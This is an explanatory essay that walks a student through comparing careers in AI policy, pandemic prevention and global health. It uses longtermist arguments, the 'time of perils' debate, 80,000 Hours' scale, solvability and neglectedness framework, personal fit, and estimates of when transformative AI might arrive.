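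The rule would work well if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless, because the chance of getting an excellent one would then be almost all that mattered. Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations that start out good enough would drift towards the best possible future over time. But a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care, so a future under one could be decent but far from the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore also recommends work on the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century, for example by preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI.

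### If the danger never ends

These calculations assume that humanity will probably last a long time if it survives this century. Thorstad asks what happens if later centuries are just as dangerous. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1−r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

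The whole future is worth only 4v if r is 20%, slightly above Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, but 999v if r is 0.1%.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1−r)/r for the later ones, a total of v/r. The project's value is therefore f·r × v/r, or f·v, which does not depend on the level of risk.

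For example, a 10% cut in a 20% risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If the risk were 2%, the same proportional cut would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth 50v, so the gain would again be 0.1v. The gain is the same because a higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but makes survival worth proportionally less.

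A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal, but no single career will remove a tenth of the world's existential risk. Suppose the student could instead give $10,000 a year to malaria nets for 40 years, which would save about 100 lives. If a century is worth ten billion lives, she would have to cut this century's total risk by one part in 100 million to do as much good. She might be able to, but it's no longer obvious that working on existential risk would do more good than donating.

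More generous assumptions increase the gain less than one might expect. Cutting the risk by 10% in this and every future century would gain about 0.56v. If the value of each century grew with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut this century would be worth 4.5v.

### Whether humanity is in a "time of perils"

Reducing this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose that risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v + 999v = 1,000v, and the same two-point reduction is worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, 200 times as much as before. The student would match the value of her donations by cutting this century's risk by one part in 20 billion.

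Thorstad calls the view that risk is high now but will soon fall very low the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and S is the value of the safe future after it, the project is worth:

f·v[1 − (1−r)ᴺ] + f·r(1−r)ᴺ⁻¹·S

The table applies this formula to a 10% cut in a 20% risk. Thorstad's own table starts at two centuries.

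| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The text of a draft of the paper gives the value of the cut as 160 centuries of life if the danger lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.1%. The formula and the paper's table both give 16, and 160 is the result for a later risk of 0.01%. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion that the project has enormous value only if the danger is short-lived and later risk is very low.

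Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord similarly hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad finds these accounts too short on detail to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a united world, its government would protect 20 times as many people. Reducing existential risk would then be at most 20 times as important to that government, which Thorstad thinks is far too small an increase to explain the fall.

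The economic argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is more precise. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, risk may rise for a while but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people worried about AI and engineered viruses think it comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, although each country would prefer to let others pay for global safety. A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online discussion of the argument, suspected that the result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. If so, the student should ask whether safety research works like that.

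Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, so removing them would hardly change it. A pathogen or a hostile AI system could probably reach Mars too.

The argument that may matter most to someone considering AI work is that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting a single authority in charge of managing every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but does not assess it, saying that it raises too many questions to address in the paper. Anyone who expects AI to end the dangerous period has a reason to think that the next few decades are unusually important, though a single authority could also make a bad future permanent.

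Defenders can also reply that even a small chance of a time of perils makes reducing risk much more valuable. If the student gives a 10% chance to one century of danger followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to constant danger, the 10% cut is worth about 2.1v, 21 times its value under constant danger alone. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that humans survive for a billion years very high or very low. A constant risk of 20% per century implies that kind of confidence, since it leaves humanity about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting even 5,000 years. This is probably the strongest reply, but it makes the case for existential-risk work depend heavily on a scenario that the student may consider unlikely.

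 makes the case for existential-risk work depend heavily on a scenario that she may consider unlikely.

### The case from people already alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley leave distant generations out of the calculation. They put the risk of AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war killing at least 5 billion people at 17% over a century, based mostly on Ord's estimates. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade. They conclude that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

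They then ask whether the US government should spend $400 billion over a decade on measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They judge that this would lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

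The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. The programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk that Shulman and Thornley start from. If the true risk is only a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even. Their argument about pandemics is more secure because it uses a disaster that has already happened. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8%.

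It may not make sense to fund every programme to avert a catastrophe, even if each one passes a cost-benefit test. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) describes a society that faces five potential catastrophes and may be right to avert only three, even though the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

A good investment for the US government may be a poor one for a donor who cares equally about people everywhere. A 0.1-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, 20 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point cut is more realistic, but that would still cost $16,000 per life. The best parts of the programme would save lives for less than the average, and a career might help direct public money that would never have gone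 to malaria. Still, their figures don't show that someone who counts only living people should prefer this work to global health.

Shulman and Thornley also advise longtermists to argue for ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. Taken literally, strong longtermism could require heavy taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They think a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They also accept a few projects that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, if the public is willing to pay for them.

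### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates of the future invite another objection. Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory that always favours such gambles "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

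Their main reply comes from Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each gamble has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before it but a vastly larger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical gamble. To avoid this, they must refuse some step and say that no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a minute drop in the odds, which is also hard to accept.

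There could also be an upper limit on how good a future can be, and a hundred billion people living wonderful lives might already be close to it. As *Beyond Existential Risk* explains, no outcome would then be good enough to justify a serious sacrifice for a very small chance of achieving it. Preventing extinction would still matter, but 10²⁴ future people would no longer count for ten billion times as much as 10¹⁴.

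The objection may also have less force against a career than against a donation. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, so a $10,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. But if 3,000 people working full time on AI risk together lower that chance by one percentage point, an equal share for each is about 1 in 300,000. Cycling 35 miles carries a smaller risk of death, about one in a million, and people wear helmets to reduce it.

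### Not knowing whether an act helps

The student might accept this arithmetic and still doubt that she can tell which acts improve the distant future. James Lenman raised a version of this worry in 2000. Even a shopping trip can change who meets whom and which children are born, and their descendants may do great good or great harm. Greaves replied in 2016 that, for everyday choices, we have no more reason to expect unforeseen good effects than bad ones, so they cancel out in expectation.

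That reply doesn't settle the matter for a career in AI safety, where there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But they also imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future and tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, with no idea how much science would matter. People today may be missing something just as important.

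Work on asteroids shows how a well-meant project could backfire. Greaves and MacAskill use the search for asteroids as one of their clearest examples of work that helps the far future. But Thorstad reports that Ord and other leading figures in the field oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because someone could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth. Finding asteroids therefore looks safer than learning to move them.

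Some philosophers would represent the student's ignorance with a range of probabilities and call one option better only if it is better under every one. If the range includes a reasonable case in which her work does harm, this rule doesn't tell her which option is better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would make AI safety spending less effective than malaria nets, though they are less sure of this than of their own best estimates. Other ways of choosing without reliable probabilities don't require her to settle on a range.

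### What the student would do differently

If she accepts strong longtermism and expects the danger to pass, she should judge each disaster mainly by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. This favours the AI policy job if she uses the superforecasters' extinction estimates. If she chose pandemic work anyway, she would focus on pathogens that could kill everyone, and might write her thesis on how a few thousand survivors could restart agriculture.

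Maxipok is the principle that we should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who rejects it might take the same AI policy job as someone who accepts it, but work on different questions, such as who should control AGI, what legal rights digital beings should have, or whether space treaties should expire unless governments renew them.

If she thinks the danger is both high and permanent, global health and development become serious alternatives, and Adam's training as an economist looks much better. Because so much depends on whether the danger will pass, she could also research that question, for instance by studying whether safety spending has reduced the risks of earlier technologies.

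If she counted only people now alive, she would use the estimates for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, which favour pandemic work. She would also have to compare that work with malaria prevention, which has much better evidence.

For someone who mainly worries that she can't tell good long-run effects from bad ones, Greaves and MacAskill suggest researching which interventions work, or saving money until somebody knows more. She could also work on monitoring waste water for new pathogens, which could help stop an outbreak the size of COVID-19 during her own career, whether or not she is right about the next million years.

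## From a ranking of problems to one person's best option

Whichever disasters the student decides to count, she can't tell from their size how much one more person could do about them. Thousands of people may already be working on the largest problem, or nobody may know how to make progress on it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a formula that accounts for both. The original version came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

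### Three ratios

The formula splits the good that an extra person does into three ratios:

- scale: good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- solvability, or tractability: share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

When she multiplies them, the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources both cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. The same method works for an extra dollar.

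Suppose solving problem A would do 100 units of good, and 10,000 people work on it. Solving problem B would do 10 units, and 100 people work on it. Suppose also 1% more effort would solve 0.1% of either problem. One more worker adds 0.01% to the effort on A, which solves 0.001% of the problem and does 0.001 units of good. One more worker adds 1% to the effort on B, which solves 0.1% of it and does 0.01 units of good, ten times as much. Someone who would be ten times as productive in A as in B could do as much good in either.

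The example assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of the workforce solves the same share of a problem. With scale S and N workers, the good done is k·S·ln(N), where k is a constant, so the next worker adds about k·S/N, or 0.01k in A and 0.1k in B. B's advantage shrinks as people join it and disappears once it has 1,000 workers.

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, since people take the best opportunities first. The answer depends heavily on this. If the good done grew with the square root of N instead, the next worker would add k·S/(2√N), which is the same in A and B. If every worker achieved as much as the one before, A would be ten times better than B. The formula would still hold in both cases, but A would be more solvable than B, so the student couldn't assume that 1% more effort does as much for both.

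*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, gives reasons why returns might diminish slowly in some fields. Early workers may spend years finding out which projects are worth doing, which benefits people who join later. A very large problem may also contain so many separate tasks that the easy ones take a long time to run out.

### Where the numbers come from

Neglectedness is the easiest ratio to measure. About $300 billion a year goes to global health, for example, and less than $100 million to ending factory farming. But measuring it requires deciding which spending to count. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, while much ordinary biomedical research helps with it by accident. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort and lowers the solvability score if most of the useful work comes from other efforts.

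People can compare the scale of similar harms by measuring them. Cancer causes about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer is about three times as large a problem. Comparing different kinds of harm takes a judgement about values. 80,000 Hours treats a 0.01% reduction in the risk of extinction as worth 10 million years of healthy life every year, and admits that such exchange rates are extremely uncertain.

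Solvability is mostly guesswork for new problems. Past malaria campaigns give some idea of what more money would achieve, but nobody has measured how much AI risk falls when the effort to reduce it doubles.

The student also has to define the problems about equally broadly and keep each definition the same throughout. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Comparing "AI" with "engineered viruses that could kill everyone" would also set a broad problem against a narrow one. And she shouldn't measure scale by the death toll of all pandemics and then count only the people who work on engineered ones.

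### AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war

80,000 Hours converts the ratios into scores that she can add, with two points for each factor of ten. With Ord's 10% estimate, AI risk scores 16 for scale. If 3,000 people work on it, it scores about 5 for neglectedness. If doubling their number would remove 1% of the risk, it scores 4 for solvability. On the organisation's conversion table, the total of 25 means one more person lowers existential risk by about 1 in 3 million. The 1% is a guess. The benefit would also be 26 times smaller if she replaced Ord's figure with the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI.

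If she assumes that the three dangers are equally solvable, she can compare them without guessing the 1%. For pandemics and for nuclear war, the table shows the number of workers below which the next worker does more good there than on AI. It uses the superforecasters' estimates and again assumes that 3,000 people work on AI.

| Harm she counts | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
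| Extinction | 80 workers | 580 workers |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | 1,130 workers | 5,630 workers |

More than 80 people certainly work on preventing engineered pandemics, so AI ranks higher if only extinction matters. In the other three cases, the answer could depend on whether she counts arms-control diplomats or public health officials whose ordinary work also reduces the danger.

Funding is another measure. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 13 grantmakers, including Manifund, which hosts the bulletin on its site. Their entries total about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and nearly $1.9 billion expected in 2026, though some of the 2026 figures are extrapolations and a few grants may appear twice. Coefficient Giving alone expects to go from $409 million to $1 billion. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of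 Anthropic could give away about $37 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be about twice the 2026 total.

Under the formula, tripling a field's funding makes the next dollar about a third as useful, but it needn't make the student less useful, because she is offering labour. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as √(funding × talent). Tripling the funding then multiplies both the field's effective resources and the amount each extra worker adds to them by √3. Under logarithmic returns, these two changes cancel, so the number of people already in the field would matter more to her than its budget.

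*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that one of these funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biosecurity. If effort everywhere followed that split, pandemic work would be about twelve times as neglected as AI work. The student who is four times as productive in pandemic work should then choose it even if she counts only extinction, though only by about 1.3 to 1. But governments also spend money on pandemics, so the true gap is probably smaller, which would be enough to favour AI policy again.

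### Objections to the formula

*Against neglectedness* objects that the two middle quantities cancel whatever their values, so including them adds no more than multiplying and dividing by an arbitrary number. The algebra is correct, but a quantity can still be easier to estimate in parts. For example, one might estimate a city's water use by multiplying its population by the average use per person, even though population cancels there too.

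The essay is more convincing about problems whose solution is worth little until it is complete, such as a vaccine. If the work takes a fixed number of hours, the last hour is as useful as the first. 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving 10% of it for certain, so the student could measure her contribution by how much she raises the chance of success. But she would still need a reason to think that early workers raise that chance more than later ones.

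The essay also points out that a percentage increase can't be calculated for a problem nobody works on, because that would mean dividing by zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

An earlier version of the framework made it easy to count the same advantage twice. Someone could call a problem solvable because few people had tried the easy projects, then give it more points because few people worked on it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the remedy, which was to define solvability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. This works only if the person scoring the problem estimates the effect of a doubling rather than how easy the problem feels.

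Scoring problems separately also leaves out their effects on each other. 80,000 Hours calls great power conflict a "risk factor" because it could make several other catastrophes more likely. Suppose a major war has a 20% chance of happening this century and would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. Eliminating the chance of war would then reduce AI risk by one percentage point, which is about 13 times the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons. In principle, 80,000 Hours accounts for this by adding such benefits to a problem's scale, but it still guesses that working on risk factors usually does less good than working on the largest dangers directly, partly because more people already care about risk factors.

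The sum of three rough scores looks more exact than it is. If each score is typically off by one point (a factor of about three) and the errors are independent, the difference between two totals is typically off by about 2.4 points (a factor of 17). B's tenfold advantage over A is only two points, so it could easily result from errors in the scores. 80,000 Hours tells readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt" and is reasonably confident only in differences of four points (a factor of 100) or more. Few of the differences between AI, pandemics and nuclear war in this section are that large.

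### How much personal fit can change the answer

80,000 Hours lets personal fit change a problem's score by up to four points, enough to outweigh most of those differences. But the bottom of its scale describes someone who couldn't motivate herself to do the work at all, and almost anyone is 100 times better than that. For a student who could do either job competently, the difference in fit between the two is likely to be much smaller.

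How much smaller depends on the field. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, reviewed research on the share of total output that comes from the top 1% of people. For cooks and mail carriers, that share is 3–3.7%. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write 4% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations. Among start-ups funded by Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the market value.

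Suppose output in the student's field is about as unequal as those citations and follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output forms a bell curve. Someone at the 95th percentile then produces about four times as much as the median person. To be four times as productive in pandemic work as in AI policy, the student would have to be average in AI policy and better than 95% of her colleagues in pandemic work. To make up for the tenfold gap between A and B, someone who is average in B would have to be in about the top 1 in 300 in A.

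80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times, but under the same assumptions, moving from the 80th to the 95th only doubles it. In *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) dispute that job performance follows a power law. If it did, the best people would outperform others by even more.

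Citations and market value may also exaggerate differences in ability. Readers discussing *How much does performance differ between people?* online pointed out that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, even if it is nearly as good as the best one. If the bestseller's author had become a doctor instead, students would have lost very little.

It is also hard to predict where one will excel. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares hiring methods by how strongly their results correlate with job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same kind of job-related questions, have the highest correlation.

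| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 |
| Match with the person's interests | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

Earlier researchers had put the figure for mental ability tests at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues explain that those researchers corrected too heavily for the fact that employers see the job performance of only the people they hire. The current figures are averages. In about a tenth of settings, the correlation for interests is below −0.08, so people whose interests match the job tend to do slightly worse.

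Suppose structured interviews place the student at the 95th percentile for pandemic work and the 50th for AI policy. Interviews predict performance so imperfectly that she should expect to be only about 1.8 times as productive in pandemic work, not four times. This would reverse one of her earlier results, and she would now favour AI policy by about three to two when using the superforecasters' estimates for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, before considering neglectedness.

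Combining several methods predicts performance better than relying on one. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends starting with a few hours of reading and conversations, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree. It also suggests averaging the opinions of at least five people who know the field. Early results are more informative in science than in most fields. For example, scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict how much mathematicians later publish.

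### Who else would do the job

If the student turns down the AI policy job, the office will probably hire somebody else, so she can't credit herself with everything she would achieve there. Suppose she would do 10 units of good a year in the job and the runner-up would do 8. If she takes the job, the runner-up is free to do something else, perhaps worth 5 units. She therefore adds 10 − 8 + 5 = 7 units, and should take the job if her best alternative is worth less than 7. If the runner-up would leave the field and do nothing comparable, her contribution falls to 2 units.

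She will rarely know these numbers, but she can ask the employer how close the decision was and what strong candidates usually do after a rejection. Daniel and Todd suspect that performance is more unequal within highly selected groups. If so, the gap between the best applicant and the second-best may be large even when both are excellent.

Comparative advantage matters when people can coordinate. Suppose the student would do 12 units of good in AI policy and 8 in pandemic work, while a friend would do 10 in AI policy and 2 in pandemic work. The student would do more good than her friend in either job, and her own best job is AI policy. But if she takes the AI job and the friend does pandemic work, they achieve 14 units together. If she does pandemic work and the friend takes the AI job, they achieve 18. She should therefore do the pandemic work, provided the friend will take the AI job.

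A general ranking can't include facts like these. In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research*, someone about to join the organisation's staff wrote that most people's best options are outside groups that explicitly belong to effective altruism, the movement behind much of this advice. Career advisers are less likely to know about many of those jobs, so the student may have to find them herself.

### Whether anyone has to choose this way

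These calculations help someone who wants to do as much good as possible, but they don't establish that she has to. The philosopher Peter Singer came close to arguing that she does in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), which holds that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For a career, that could mean giving up a loved profession or moving away from a sick parent.

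Bernard Williams attacked this way of thinking in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses the job, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. The reasoning about replaceability above implies that George should accept, and his family's need for income is another reason to do so.

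Williams thought this left out people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others will do if they refuse. A person's deepest commitments give her life its shape, and Williams denied that she must drop them whenever other people's actions change the total. Dropping them would damage her integrity, by which he meant the connection between her actions and her convictions.

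Defenders of impartial morality reply that integrity is not always admirable, since a fanatic can have it too. Peter Railton argued in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) that someone who wants the best results needn't calculate before every decision, because lasting friendships and commitments usually do more good than constant readiness to abandon them. This argument protects most commitments most of the time, but it makes them depend on their usefulness, which is what Williams objected to.

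Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposed a compromise that lets people give their own interests extra weight. But a large enough catastrophe can outweigh those interests at any fixed weight. Suppose the student may count her interests 1,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. With about 8 billion people alive, a career that lowered the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 300,000 would save about 27,000 lives in expectation, so the extra weight would not excuse her from taking the job even if it killed her. Someone who finds that absurd needs a firm limit on what morality can demand. Liam Murphy proposed one in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), arguing that nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did a fair share.

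Family duties are different because they aren't just the student's own interests. If she has promised to look after her father, he has a claim on her that strangers don't. 80,000 Hours' list of what makes a good job includes fit with other personal goals, but she can't trade a promise against a better salary or a more pressing problem the way she could trade a goal. An experienced nurse whose patients rely on her may also have duties that a student choosing a first job does not. She may also have a vocation, which she has no obligation to justify by its place in a ranking of problems.

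People can still use the framework to choose among jobs that respect their commitments. A student with no dependants and two acceptable offers can choose the one with the higher expected impact. But if an AI company offered her work she considered wrong, and told her that a less careful person would do it if she refused, she would be in George's position. She could not work out whether to accept by multiplying the three ratios.

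## Whether to plan for early or late arrival of transformative AI

So far, the student has compared problems as if each had a single level of risk. If she takes the AI policy job, she will also have to decide whether to plan for transformative AI arriving early or late. A plan that the government could carry out next year with existing tools will help most if transformative AI arrives soon. Supporting junior politicians who might hold high office in the late 2030s will help only if it arrives late.

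### Why the likeliest date may not be the one to plan for

A researcher deciding which arrival date to plan for should multiply the probability of each scenario by her leverage in it, meaning how much difference her work would make. By the date she thinks most likely, thousands of other people might be working on the problem, and she might add little. An unlikely early arrival could deserve more of her effort if almost nobody else is ready for it.

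The table gives an invented example, with effects far larger than one person could have. "Value" means how good the future would be if AI doesn't take over. The remaining 30% of the probability covers other dates.

| | Early arrival | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in the risk of takeover | 1.5 points | 1 point |
| Value of a future without takeover | 1 | 1.4 |
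| Product | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Her leverage is slightly higher in the early scenario (1.5 versus 1.4), but the later one still scores more than twice as much because it is much more likely. If she could reduce the early risk by 4 points, the early scenario's score would rise to 0.80, and she should plan for it even though it is less likely.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built an early model of this choice. He compared work for scenario S, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with work for scenario L, in which it takes 20 to 70 years. Like 80,000 Hours, he assumed logarithmic returns to extra work. The ratio of the two values is then:

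v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort people will make before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. The researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but their estimates still made extra work on the early scenario about three times as valuable, mainly because they expected the later problem to receive ten times as much effort.

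Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to a field today keeps it 1% larger from then on. The amount of time left no longer matters, and the ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where h is the work people have already done. The median answer for h(L)/h(S) was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work for the later date about 50% more valuable than work for the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

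Only five people answered most of his questions, and they disagreed widely. In the first model, the ratio ranges from 0.12, using the answer least favourable to early work on every question, to 153, using the most favourable. His dates are also outdated, since Scenario S ran until 2035, which is the middle date in a more recent comparison.

### Three dates and two kinds of impact

MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor made that comparison in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill and Taylor use the full automation of AI research and development as their milestone, and ask what the world would probably look like if this happened by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

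| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's top US companies | Probably the US, though perhaps with a new company or a government project; China has a substantial chance | The US or China, about equally likely |
| State of the world | Much like today, with limited use of AI outside software and no binding treaties on it | A decade's experience of AI at today's level or above | AI deeply integrated into the economy |
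| Progress afterwards | Very fast, driven by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (the value after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is P × V. For example, someone can raise P by finding ways to control AI systems, or raise V by making it harder to use AI to stage a coup.

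Suppose the probability of avoiding a takeover, P, is 0.8, and the value of the future if one is avoided, V, is 0.25. The expected value is P × V, so raising P by 0.01 adds 0.0025, and raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008. If V were 0.5, the same increase in P would add twice as much. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in scenarios where people would use the future well afterwards. Arguments about early and late arrival often leave this out.

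### What the future is worth in each scenario

The future may go better if transformative AI arrives later. Progress after its arrival would probably be slower, partly because early automation would speed up software first, while a later surge is more likely to depend on building chip factories. Governments would have more warning and could use AI systems they still controlled to help them respond. The world would also have eight to eighteen more years of research in fields such as philosophy and the design of institutions.

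On the other side, MacAskill and Taylor think that China is more likely to lead if AI arrives later, and that a Chinese lead is more likely to end with a handful of people in control of nearly everything. If AI arrives later, there are also more years before it in which a war or an engineered pandemic could do lasting damage.

Each of them estimated four probabilities for each date. Every estimate assumes that there is no AI takeover and that the dangers in the rows above it have been avoided. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources. "Good-enough values" are those that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. The last row covers failures such as people locking in their values too early, or groups with different values failing to make deals.

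| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Putting good-enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
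| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

They leave out a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if everything in the table goes well, because they have no strong view on how it varies with the arrival date. MacAskill's products are at most about a quarter of Taylor's, but only the ratios between dates matter here. The future is worth more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, by about 30% on Taylor's estimates and 50% on MacAskill's.

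They also report that it is worth 55–90% more than after arrival in 2045. Taylor's figure, the upper end of that range, is too high because of an arithmetic error. She gives the product of her four estimates for 2045 as 0.14, but it is 0.157, which lowers her figure from 93% to about 75%. The three dates still rank in the same order.

Taylor explains roughly how she reached her first row. For 2027, she gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and a 22% chance that someone then seizes power. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and a 50% chance that it then leads to extreme concentration. Together these give about a 24% chance of extreme concentration. For 2035, China's chance of the lead rises to 30%, but the risk of a coup in the US falls to 10%, and the total falls to about 20%.

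However, that row accounts for little of the difference between 2027 and 2035. The first two rows together make the 2035 future only 4% better on Taylor's estimates and 6% better on MacAskill's. Nearly all the rest of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to check. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row. They name extreme concentration of power as the main factor that makes an early arrival less valuable. This fits the table only if one also counts milder forms, such as rule by 100 people, which they include under values.

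MacAskill and Taylor admit that they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made their estimates on another day. They began by expecting later dates to be better, and changed their minds mainly when they considered China. Their argument that V belongs in the calculation is much stronger than their estimates of V. The student could use 1.4 to see whether her choice changes, as it did in the invented example, but she shouldn't treat that number as a measurement.

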